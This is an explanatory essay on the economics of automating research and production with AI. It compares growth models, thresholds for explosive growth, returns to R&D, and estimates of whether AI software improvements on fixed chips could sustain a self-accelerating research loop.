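The surge ends when the number of artificial researchers stops rising so quickly. In the example with all the chips, technology is growing by about 28% a year at the end of the decade. If the stock of chips then stays constant, growth falls to about 3% within ten years. The surge also depends on extra researchers being useful. With λ at 0.1 and β at 0.3, which give the same r, technology would be only about 1.2 times as advanced after the first decade.

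But a temporary surge in research could have a permanent effect if the researchers used it to invent robots that could do everyone else's work. Trammell and Korinek make this argument, noting that machines able to do all production tasks are possible in principle. Once such robots existed, growth would no longer depend on sustaining the surge. This supports the view that automated research could trigger explosive growth, even if most of the growth came from automated production. The argument assumes that research is the main obstacle to creating these robots. If they also required decades of building factories or collecting experience, faster research would save less time.

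Research might also depend on production for information, because companies and laboratories learn partly by making and using things. Trammell and Korinek suggest that even a large number of artificial Einsteins might run short of information if the rest of the economy stayed much the same. For example, an AI model trained on most of the internet might need data on what people learn in their jobs before it could improve much further.

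The two kinds of automation would also affect workers differently. If machines could do all production, nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital, although wages might rise or fall. If machines could do only research, workers would probably keep a substantial share of income, because production would still require their labor.

A boom led by research would also give less warning. Trammell and Korinek report that as of 2025 economic data, including data on the supply chains for robots and computers, showed little sign that machines were starting to replace labour on a large scale. This is some evidence that a boom led by production was not close, but it is weaker evidence against one led by research, because artificial researchers could make rapid progress before they had much effect on the economy.

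### How automating both closes the gap

So far, extra machines have added almost nothing to output in the research-only case, because each needed a worker. If machines can do more of the work in production, each advance in technology pays for more of them, and some of them can do research. Trammell and Korinek write output as

output = A × K^α

where K is the number of machines and α is the percentage by which output rises when there are 1% more machines. The number of workers is constant. Since the number of machines grows in step with output, a 1% advance in technology eventually leads to 1/(1 − α)% more machines. Growth is explosive if

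λ/(1 − α) > β

or, equivalently, if r is greater than 1 − α. The table shows what this means when a 1% advance in technology makes research 3% harder, as it does with λ at 1 and β at 3.

| Extra output from 1% more machines | Extra artificial researchers from a 1% advance in technology | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Slows down |
| 0.33% | 1.5% | Slows down |
| 0.67% | 3% | Stays steady |
| 0.95% | 20% | Accelerates |

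With an r of 1/3, growth becomes explosive once α exceeds two-thirds, about twice its present value, so machines would not have to do everything. If they could do everything and natural resources set no limit, α would be 1 and growth would be explosive no matter how quickly ideas got harder to find.

Natural resources might eventually become the scarce input and slow growth down again, even if production and research are fully automated. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first, because resources account for a small share of income today.

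This reinvestment can begin before the whole economy grows. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single AI company can spend its rising revenue on chips and data, which then improve its models. They think this is obviously happening already. But AI companies still get much of their money from investors betting on future income. AI has had much less effect on other firms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

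### A condition for explosive growth

Trammell and Korinek's basic model treats research as a single activity, but returns to research vary widely between fields. Davidson and colleagues therefore separate research on AI software, research on computer chips and all other research. In their model, growth is explosive if

1 × fS + 5 × fH + 0.53 × fA + fY > 1

Each f is the share of the tasks once done by people that AI has taken over in one part of the economy.

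| Symbol | Part of the economy | Weight | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| fS | Research on AI software | 1 | r is about 1 |
| fH | Research on chips | 5 | r is about 5 |
| fA | General research | 0.53 | r is about 0.32, divided by a labour share of about 0.6 |
| fY | Production | 1 | Output grows in proportion to AI's share of the work |

The values of r come mainly from Bloom and colleagues' figures and, for software, from a study of progress in language models.

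The sum measures how many further AI workers the economy eventually gains for each one it adds. Suppose AI does a fifth of all chip research and the number of AI workers rises by 1%. Chip research effort then rises by 0.2%, and with an r of 5, chips eventually become 1% better. The same spending on chips can then run 1% more AI workers, which is just enough to sustain the loop. Better software helps similarly, by letting each chip run more AI workers. General research and production help by raising output, which pays for more chips.

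The next table applies the condition to several combinations.

| What AI does | Sum |
|---|---|
| 20% of chip research | 1.00 |
| 13.3% of all tasks, in every part of the economy | 1.00 |
| All software research | 1.00 |
| All production | 1.00 |
| All general research | 0.53 |
| All general research and 47% of production | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

In this model, automating software research alone reaches the threshold for an explosion only when AI does all of it, and automating all general research alone never reaches it. Automating a percentage point of general research counts for about half as much as automating a percentage point of production, so an AI that excelled at medicine, farming and materials science would not set off an explosion by itself. The special importance of research in the model comes from work on AI and chips, not from science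 at large.

However, a percentage point of research is much less work than a percentage point of production. If general research were 2% of all work, automating all of it would add 0.53 to the sum, while automating the same number of hours in production would add about 0.02. General research would add about 26 times as much per hour. The model therefore supports the claim that research matters more per task, even outside AI and chips.

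In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give chip research about ten times the weight of production. Under the formula, chip research has five times the weight of production and roughly ten times the weight of general research.

The weight for chips is also one of the least certain numbers. If half of the progress in chips came from other fields, the weight would be 2.5, and AI would have to do 40% of chip research instead of 20%. The threshold for automating every part of the economy equally would rise from 13% to 20%.

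Growth would also speed up below the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate, while automating 13% would make growth explosive. Each further increase in automation raises growth by more because the output of each round of extra AI workers pays for another round. If 100 extra workers lead to 50 more, who lead to 25 more, and so on, the total is 200. If every 100 lead to 90 more, the total is 1,000, and if every 100 lead to another 100, the total has no limit.

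These thresholds are surprisingly low partly because Davidson and colleagues assume a σ of exactly 1 between tasks. Under this assumption, work that only people can do never caps output, even if it makes up 87% of tasks. They accept that such bottlenecks matter in reality, but find that growth could still be explosive if AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

### Why the threshold gives no date

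Davidson and colleagues also simulated the last combination in the table, in which AI does all software research and 5% of everything else. Simulated output reached infinity within six years. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress but left out bottlenecks, and they call it an illustrative "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. The six years begin once AI has taken over this work, so the simulation does not predict when that will happen.

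Automating software research alone would only bring the sum to the threshold of 1. The 5% automation elsewhere adds another 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from chip research. If the weight for chips were 2.5, the sum would fall from 1.33 to 1.20. Growth would still be explosive, but the feedback loop would be weaker.

Growth accelerates past the threshold, but the acceleration can be very slow. The table illustrates this with a simpler loop, in which a single quantity feeds back into its own growth. It shows how long the quantity takes to reach infinity for different loop strengths and initial growth rates.

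| Strength of the loop | Starts by growing 3% a year | Starts by tripling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | About 3,400 years | About 91 years |
| 1.33 | About 100 years | About 3 years |

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, while the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled every year. A feedback loop that starts with AI can therefore move much faster than an equally strong one that starts with the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues warn that growth might take many decades to explode in an economy just above the threshold.

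Equations of this kind also treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to produce the next. Ord shows why this matters using a loop in which each turn adds the square of the current level of ability. If progress is continuous, ability becomes infinite within a finite time. If each turn takes a fixed time, ability still grows extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite. Rising growth rates aren't enough to tell which of these is happening. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its ability would grow at an ever faster rate without ever becoming infinite.

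In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI was to the threshold in software research, leaving out the effects of extra money. They measured AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimated that the increase since early 2025 had been at most about 9% per point, even accepting the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported, which they thought was probably too high. Because this figure is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, it may understate how close the latest models were to the threshold.

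## Research's small share of wages and spending

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who made the case for broad automation in a 2025 piece published by Epoch AI, started with what human researchers have done so far, whereas the models of the research loop start with what artificial researchers might do. They calculated that research accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, since 1988. Americans also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They concluded that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work, even once it can also do research.

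### Where the figures come from

The table breaks down US labour productivity growth in private businesses other than farms, averaged over 1987–2024. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 0.9 |
| – of which research that firms own | 0.1 |
| Changes in workers' education and experience | 0.3 |
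| Total factor productivity (TFP) | 0.9 |
| – of which spillovers from private research | 0.2 |
| All labour productivity growth (parts rounded) | 2.0 |

Erdil and Barnett used figures for a period ending in 2022, in which labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year and TFP by 0.8%. Private research contributed 0.2 percentage points. For government research, they relied on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which attributed about a quarter of TFP growth to that research, or another 0.2 points. Private and government research together contributed 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of labour productivity growth.

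Fieldhouse and Mertens studied every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies. They tried to isolate unexpected changes unrelated to the state of the economy, then tracked productivity for 15 years afterwards. A 1% increase in the stock of government research raised productivity by about 0.2%, mostly after 8 to 15 years. Military research had no clear effect. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2024), in *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, attributed roughly a quarter of productivity growth to government-funded research, but a December 2025 revision of their original paper lowered the estimate to a fifth.

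The official estimate of how much private research contributes to output depends on an assumed rate of return. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018), the stock of private research (past spending, less what had become obsolete) grew by about $55 billion in 2016. The statisticians assumed that each extra dollar adds 30 cents a year to output, so the increase added about $16 billion, or 0.1% of American output. Assuming a 60% return would have doubled that contribution.

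The statisticians assumed a return of 10% for government research, while Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate 140% to 210% for non-military government research. Erdil and Barnett's total therefore combines a low assumed return on private research with a very high estimated return on public research. If private research returned 100% a year, it would contribute almost 0.7 points, which is most of TFP growth.

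According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the official 0.2 points also measure only the value that spills over to other firms, and a full account has to include the benefit to the firms that do the research. That benefit is the 0.1 points listed under capital in the table, and including it raises research's share to about 25%. This may be slightly too high, because Sveikauskas warns in *R&D and Productivity Growth* that counting both business and government research as investment involves some double counting.

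The way new capital is counted makes a bigger difference to research's share of growth. Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of labour productivity growth to new capital, but firms keep buying machines partly because technology keeps making those machines more useful. Each 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1.5%, once people have reinvested the gains, so the 0.4 points from research become 0.6, or about 32% of the total. Jones, who doesn't count capital separately, credits new ideas with half of the growth in American output per person since 1950.

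Comín (2002), in *R&D? A Small Contribution to Productivity Growth*, used a different method and reached a lower figure. If new designs were very valuable to the firms that own them, more firms would do research until the extra profit was gone. Research spending is only about 2% of output, so Comín inferred that the designs can't be worth very much.

| Accounting | Growth from research (points a year) | Total growth (% a year) | Share |
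|---|---|---|---|
| Comín | Less than 0.3–0.5 | 2.2 | Less than 14–23% |
| Erdil and Barnett | 0.4 | 1.9 | 21% |
| Newer data, including firms' own returns | 0.5 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Erdil and Barnett, plus the capital that research attracts | 0.6 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Jones | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |

Erdil and Barnett's 20% is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range. But only Jones's figure reaches half, and he gets it by crediting research with all the TFP growth he can't otherwise explain.

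### When pay measures a contribution

Erdil and Barnett don't derive their 20 to 1 ratio of spending on labour to spending on research, but it is about right. Workers receive roughly 60% of income in an economy of nearly $30 trillion, or about $17 trillion, while private research costs about $1 trillion, including equipment. Erdil and Barnett argue that automating whatever the economy pays most for would create the most value.

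This rule works when pay reflects what people contribute. Suppose bakers earn £15 an hour. If another hour of baking adds £18 worth of bread, the bakery gains by adding that hour. It stops adding hours when another would add only £15, so the wage equals the value of the last hour's work. If wages are 60% of an economy's income, 1% more work then adds about 0.6% to output. Economists call this 0.6 the *output elasticity* of labour.

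Even for ordinary work, wages only approximately match the value of what workers produce, because many firms can charge more than their costs. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) puts the average markup in the American economy at about 20%, so an extra $15 of labour produces about $18 of goods.

Pay understates the value of research much more than the value of ordinary work. If rivals copy a haulage firm's better way of packing lorries, the firm receives none of what they and their customers save. It therefore stops paying for research when its own gains no longer cover the cost, even though more research would still benefit everyone else. The gains from research also last longer, since a good packing method can save journeys for decades, whereas an hour of driving moves a load only once.

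Economists have tried to measure the difference by comparing the return to the firm (the private return) with the return to everyone (the social return). Okumura cites a 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found a social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%, and a 2019 study by Brian Lucking and colleagues that found 57.7% and 13.6%. These studies counted the sales a firm takes from its rivals as part of its private return. Okumura argues that this greatly overstates the firm's gain. The firm has to pay to produce the extra goods and lower its price to sell them, and if it was already producing the most profitable amount, selling slightly more adds nothing to its profit. With this correction, the social return on research by American companies with patents is 6.24 times the private return.

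If that ratio held for all private research, $1 trillion spent on research would contribute as much as about $6 trillion spent on something whose full value goes to the buyer. That is still only about a third of the country's wage bill.

Spillovers also weaken a check that Erdil and Barnett make on their own numbers. New capital contributes about 50% of labour productivity growth and private research about 10%, and Americans spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research. Both ratios are five to one, but this is weaker evidence that spending follows contribution than it seems, because the 10% consists of spillovers, which the firms that pay for research don't receive. The benefit those firms do receive is 0.1 points a year, against 0.8 for other capital, a ratio of eight to one.

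### What a dollar of research returns

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers estimated the social return without tracing any spillovers, by considering an economy that stopped innovating for one year. It would save a year's research spending, but its income would remain a year behind where it would have been.

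Suppose innovation raises income by 1.8% a year and research costs 2.7% of output. Skipping a year of research lowers output by 1.8% in every later year. If people value income 5% less for each year they wait for it, the total loss is worth 1.8%/5%, or 36% of a year's output. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of about $13 for every dollar of research. After allowing for slow adoption and the investment needed to use new ideas, Jones and Summers found it hard to get the return below $4. Counting better health and benefits to other countries could raise it above $20.

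The $13 figure is based on the assumption that research spending causes all growth in income per person, which Erdil and Barnett deny. If research causes only 20% of that growth, the return falls to about $2.70, still more than twice the $1.00 to $1.20 that a dollar of ordinary wages produces. Research can therefore account for a small share of growth and still be an unusually good use of money.

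Later work mostly supports high returns. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* finds that Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates for public research broadly agree with those for private research and for research as a whole. It also estimates that the increases in research spending authorised by the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law, would raise US productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more if Congress fully funded them. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) studied 69 other countries and found that productivity there rose for about 12 years after an increase in American public research, most of all in poorer countries. The worldwide return was about twice the domestic one, so American growth figures leave out about half of the benefit.

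Comín doubts such estimates mainly because well-managed firms may both do more research and be more productive for other reasons. In studies that allow for permanent differences between firms or industries, the effect of research almost disappears. This is a serious problem for estimates of private research's effect, but it matters less for Fieldhouse and Mertens, because they studied changes in federal budgets, which don't depend on how well a particular firm is run.

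### Doubling research or doubling labour

Erdil and Barnett point out that even if research caused all TFP growth, its output elasticity would be only about 0.3, the value implied by Bloom, Jones and colleagues' estimates. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) arrives at a similar 0.38 by dividing TFP growth of 1.61% a year by research growth of 4.2%. Both figures are well below labour's 0.6. Erdil and Barnett think the true elasticity is lower still, at about a fifth of labour's, or 0.12.

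Suppose an economy has 1 million researchers and 20 million other workers, all earning the same. If the elasticity of output is 0.3 for researchers and 0.6 for other workers, doubling the number of researchers eventually multiplies output by 2^0.3, or 1.23, while doubling the number of other workers multiplies it by 2^0.6, or 1.52.

| What doubles | Workers added | Extra output | Extra output per million workers added |
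|---|---|---|---|
| Research (elasticity 0.3) | 1 million | 23% | 23% |
| Research (elasticity 0.12) | 1 million | 9% | 9% |
| Other work (elasticity 0.6) | 20 million | 52% | 2.6% |

Doubling ordinary labour adds more than twice as much output as doubling research, but research costs a twentieth as much. Each added researcher therefore raises output by about as much as nine ordinary workers, or more than three with Erdil and Barnett's lower elasticity. An added ordinary worker would raise output more than an added researcher only if the elasticity of research were below about 0.04.

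Erdil and Barnett are therefore right that automating ordinary work would add more in total than automating research, if AI expands both kinds of work by the same proportion. But each added researcher would still contribute more than each added worker in other jobs, as those who emphasise research argue.

However, an AI company doesn't have to expand both in proportion. The next table shows the eventual effect of adding 20 million artificial workers to the same economy, depending on the work they do.

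| Where the 20 million go | Extra output, research elasticity 0.3 | Extra output, research elasticity 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| All to ordinary work | 52% | 52% |
| Same split as existing workers (about 1 million to research) | 83% | 62% |
| All to research | 149% | 44% |
| Best possible split | 164% (12.7 million to research) | 74% (5.8 million to research) |

If research and ordinary work get the same number of new workers, research produces the larger total gain with the higher elasticity, while ordinary work produces a slightly larger one with the lower elasticity. In either case, the best split puts a much larger share of the new workers into research than the 1 in 21 workers who are there now.

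### Slow results and large changes

Extra lorry drivers can move goods the day they start work, whereas extra researchers first have to discover something. If the number of researchers would otherwise have grown by 4% a year and extra ones don't get in each other's way, the research equation implies that doubling their number raises output by only about 1% after one year, 9% after ten and 21% after fifty. A million more ordinary workers would raise output by 3% at once, and a million more researchers would take almost three years to exceed that, even if firms adopted every idea immediately. With the delays of 8 to 15 years that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, it might take a decade or more. Faster artificial researchers could shorten the search for ideas, but not necessarily the time firms take to adopt them.

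Elasticities also describe small changes, such as 1% more labour, but AI might multiply the amount of labour many times over. The figure of 52% assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, is 1. If it is 0.5, close to the estimates for today's economy, doubling the number of workers without adding capital raises output by only 43%. Even an unlimited number of workers could raise output to no more than 2.5 times its original level. If capital doubled along with labour, though, output would double too.

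The figures for research are just as uncertain at this scale. Assigning all 20 million artificial workers to research would increase the number of researchers 21-fold. American research effort has grown by about that much since the 1930s, but laboratories, universities and industries had more than 80 years to grow with it. Nobody has seen a sudden increase of that size, and heavy duplication of work or queues for equipment could greatly delay the gains.

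### Productivity growth without researchers

Erdil and Barnett attribute only half of TFP growth to research. They attribute much of the rest to better management, the spread of existing knowledge and *learning by doing* (people get better at making something the more of it they make). All of these might speed up if AI took over ordinary work.

Suppose the cost of a product falls by 20% each time the total number made doubles. If production grows by 3% a year, that total doubles about every 23 years. If robots let production grow by 30% a year, it doubles in less than three years, so costs fall almost nine times as fast without any more research. Cheaper products would leave more money to invest in robots, which would raise production again. This is one reason Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could raise growth to perhaps ten times its present rate or more.

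The strength of this loop would depend on how much productivity growth comes from practice, which can't be determined from the official statistics. The TFP figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics cover new technology, greater efficiency, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. After subtracting about 0.2 points each for private and public research, about 0.5 points a year remain. Good management and learning by doing probably explain part of this, but so might research done in other countries. De Souza and colleagues found spillovers from the United States to other countries, and spillovers presumably also flow in the other direction.

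Learning by doing may also depend on research to supply new products. Candle makers could have become very efficient without ever producing an electric light. If each product eventually stops getting much cheaper, learning by doing will continue only as long as someone keeps designing new ones. On the other hand, much of what people learn on factory floors never appears in a research budget. An AI system that ran a production line and kept improving it would usually be counted as doing ordinary work, even though some of its improvements would be new ideas that other factories could copy.

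### What firms would pay AI to do

Spillovers are also why Erdil and Barnett expect firms to use most of their AI systems for ordinary work, for example by renting them out as accountants instead of having them look for new drugs. High social returns, if anything, strengthen this argument, because when the social return is six times the private one, most of the value of a firm's research goes to others.

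In the example with 20 million artificial workers, firms following today's incentives would assign about 1 million to research, while the best split would assign 6 to 13 million. So Erdil and Barnett could be right about what most AI systems will do, even if society would gain from using many more for research.

Governments, which already fund about a quarter of American research, could change this by paying for the research themselves. Private incentives are also stronger in some fields than in others. An AI company that finds a better training method can immediately use it to make its own products cheaper or more capable, and can keep the method secret for a while. Erdil and Barnett doubt, for separate reasons, that AI research would take off first. They think that improving software soon requires more chips for testing, and that AI able to do everything a researcher does could already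 do most other jobs.

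## Whether better AI software alone can sustain the loop

Erdil and Barnett's doubt about chips for testing concerns what could be the fastest version of the research loop, in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. Software here means everything except the chips, including a model's design, its training methods and data, and the tools developers give it afterwards. A better algorithm can run on existing chips immediately, whereas new chips need factories. If software alone could sustain the loop, AI might improve enormously before much else in the economy had changed.

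### Three rounds on fixed chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a simplified example. A set of chips runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. After the next doubling they can run four. Each doubling takes more papers than the last, because the easiest improvements come first. The table compares a version in which each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last with one in which it takes three times as many.

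| Round | Artificial researchers | Papers needed (r = 1.7) | Months taken | Papers needed (r = 0.63) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |

When r is 1.7, each round takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all the rounds together take no more than eight months. When r is 0.63, each round takes 50% longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

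The general condition follows from the definition of r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one, but twice as many researchers are now doing it, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, and progress is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Trammell and Korinek's model of automated research has the same threshold, but for the whole economy's technology instead of AI software. The formula assumes λ is 1. A lower λ does not move the threshold but makes the change in doubling time more gradual. With an r of 3, for example, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last if λ is 1 and 79% as long if λ is 0.5.

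Software could improve rapidly for a year even if the loop is too weak to accelerate. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to how much the best AI systems improved per year in 2025, though some of that improvement came from more and better chips. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

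No such loop could run forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r would fall to zero as software approached it. Forethought sees no good reason to think that limit is just above human ability. Developers will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that learning could still become much more efficient.

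### Estimates of r for AI software

If software and research effort both grow steadily, dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort gives r. Epoch AI made the main early estimates, and its researchers Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed the methods in 2024. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought collected this estimate and several others.

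| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data required | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought calculated the last figure itself and has little confidence in it. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Forethought gives more weight to the estimate for image recognition, and reports a preliminary finding by Epoch AI that r is at least as high for language models.

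Forethought then made several corrections to its estimate of r. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as ways of running a model faster, and this might double r. New abilities that don't appear in measures of efficiency might double it again. Forethought's best guess for r was therefore between 1 and 4.

But all the estimates come from a period when researchers had more chips each year. Some of the progress credited to more researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. Researchers may also have made the easiest discoveries at each new scale, which they couldn't keep doing if the number of chips stopped growing. Forethought lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for these effects. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 71% as long. The corrections rest on judgement rather than measurement,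 and the final range is no more decisive than Epoch AI's original one.

Cunningham and colleagues instead account for the growing number of chips by counting those that run experiments as part of research effort. They assume that total research effort triples each year, because staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They also use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, which makes r equal to 1.

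The result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress, so the next table applies the paper's method to other estimates it cites. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
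| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All AI software, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All AI software, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

### Whether experiments hold up the thinking

Artificial researchers could have millions of ideas for better algorithms, but testing them requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 to train the models it released and the other 90% to run experiments.

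Better software lets the chips run more artificial researchers, but the number of experiments stays the same. How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Suppose σ is 0.7, r is 3, and thinking and experiments matter equally at first. The loop accelerates only while r, multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort from 1% more thinking, is above 1.

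| Software compared with the start | Research effort compared with the start | Extra effort from 1% more thinking | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 times | 0.50% | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 0.43% | 1.3 |
| 5 times | 2.0 times | 0.33% | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 0.27% | 0.8 |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 0.12% | 0.4 |

Progress stops accelerating once software is about five times as good as at the start. Even unlimited thinking would raise research effort only fivefold. If r were 2, at the top of Forethought's range, the loop would not accelerate at all.

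Davidson and Eth's main reply is that better algorithms can increase the number of experiments. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many training experiments. If the computation needed for an experiment falls as quickly as the computation needed for thinking, experiments no longer limit the pace of research, whatever the value of σ.

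Forethought also expects artificial researchers to learn more from each experiment. They could find mistakes before running an experiment, or stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. They could also work more on tools and instructions for existing models, which don't require large experiments.

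The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies' use of researchers and chips varied with their relative prices. In one specification, they treated experiments of any size as useful and found that research labor easily replaces chips, but in the other, they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models and found that it hardly replaces chips at all.

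Cunningham and colleagues call these results inconclusive and suggest that AI companies run a direct test, giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Algorithms that need scale, data or time

A second problem with a fixed supply of chips is that some algorithms are useful only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If companies stopped building larger models, they would lose the extra benefit from such designs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which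 better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power, and then progress stops.

Davidson accepts that this weakens the software loop but guesses that the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time, so growing scale can't account for much of the measured progress. He wants companies to publish the data needed to check this.

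Some of what people call algorithmic progress may also come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If so, automated researchers would have to keep improving data as well as algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering out poor text gives a one-off gain, but that AI might produce much of the data used in later stages of training.

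Pretraining the most powerful models also takes months, so a loop that had to wait for each new model could not run in days. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each improvement to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, they could train a model with ten times as much effective computation in a third of the time. Training time would delay the acceleration but might not prevent it.

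### How far models fell short in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole loop, which they wrote as a product of three numbers:

r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better software) > 1

The analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. Based on past models, a 1% improvement in software efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when that gain increases research effort by at least 1%. A full point would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15%, but the estimated increase is at most 9%.

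Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If each point raised research productivity by 15%, the compounded gain between the two models would be more than ninefold. Anthropic's engineers reported only a fourfold rise, and total research effort grows proportionally less than engineers' speed because research needs chips as well as labour.

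The result is sensitive to r. If AI software improves tenfold a year and r is 2.1, each point has to add only about 7%. The reported fourfold rise works out to about 9% a point, which would be more than enough. The estimate therefore depends as much on uncertain figures for past software progress as on how useful AI is to researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle number from company spending. Older data suggest that each extra point on the index makes an artificial researcher roughly 15% to 30% more productive. The effect on total research effort is smaller because only a share of research spending goes to running artificial researchers. That share would have to be at least half for the effect to reach the 15% threshold. No company has published its share, but it may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute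 going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even if AI crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. If a program already uses its chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, for example, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" to end unless AI can also speed up the parts that remain slow.

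### The loss figures of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published some of the internal data that outsiders had lacked. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the ability to predict text is the source of a model's intelligence and that later training mostly harnesses it. He hoped AI companies would use the measure to set shared safety limits.

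According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers loss figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

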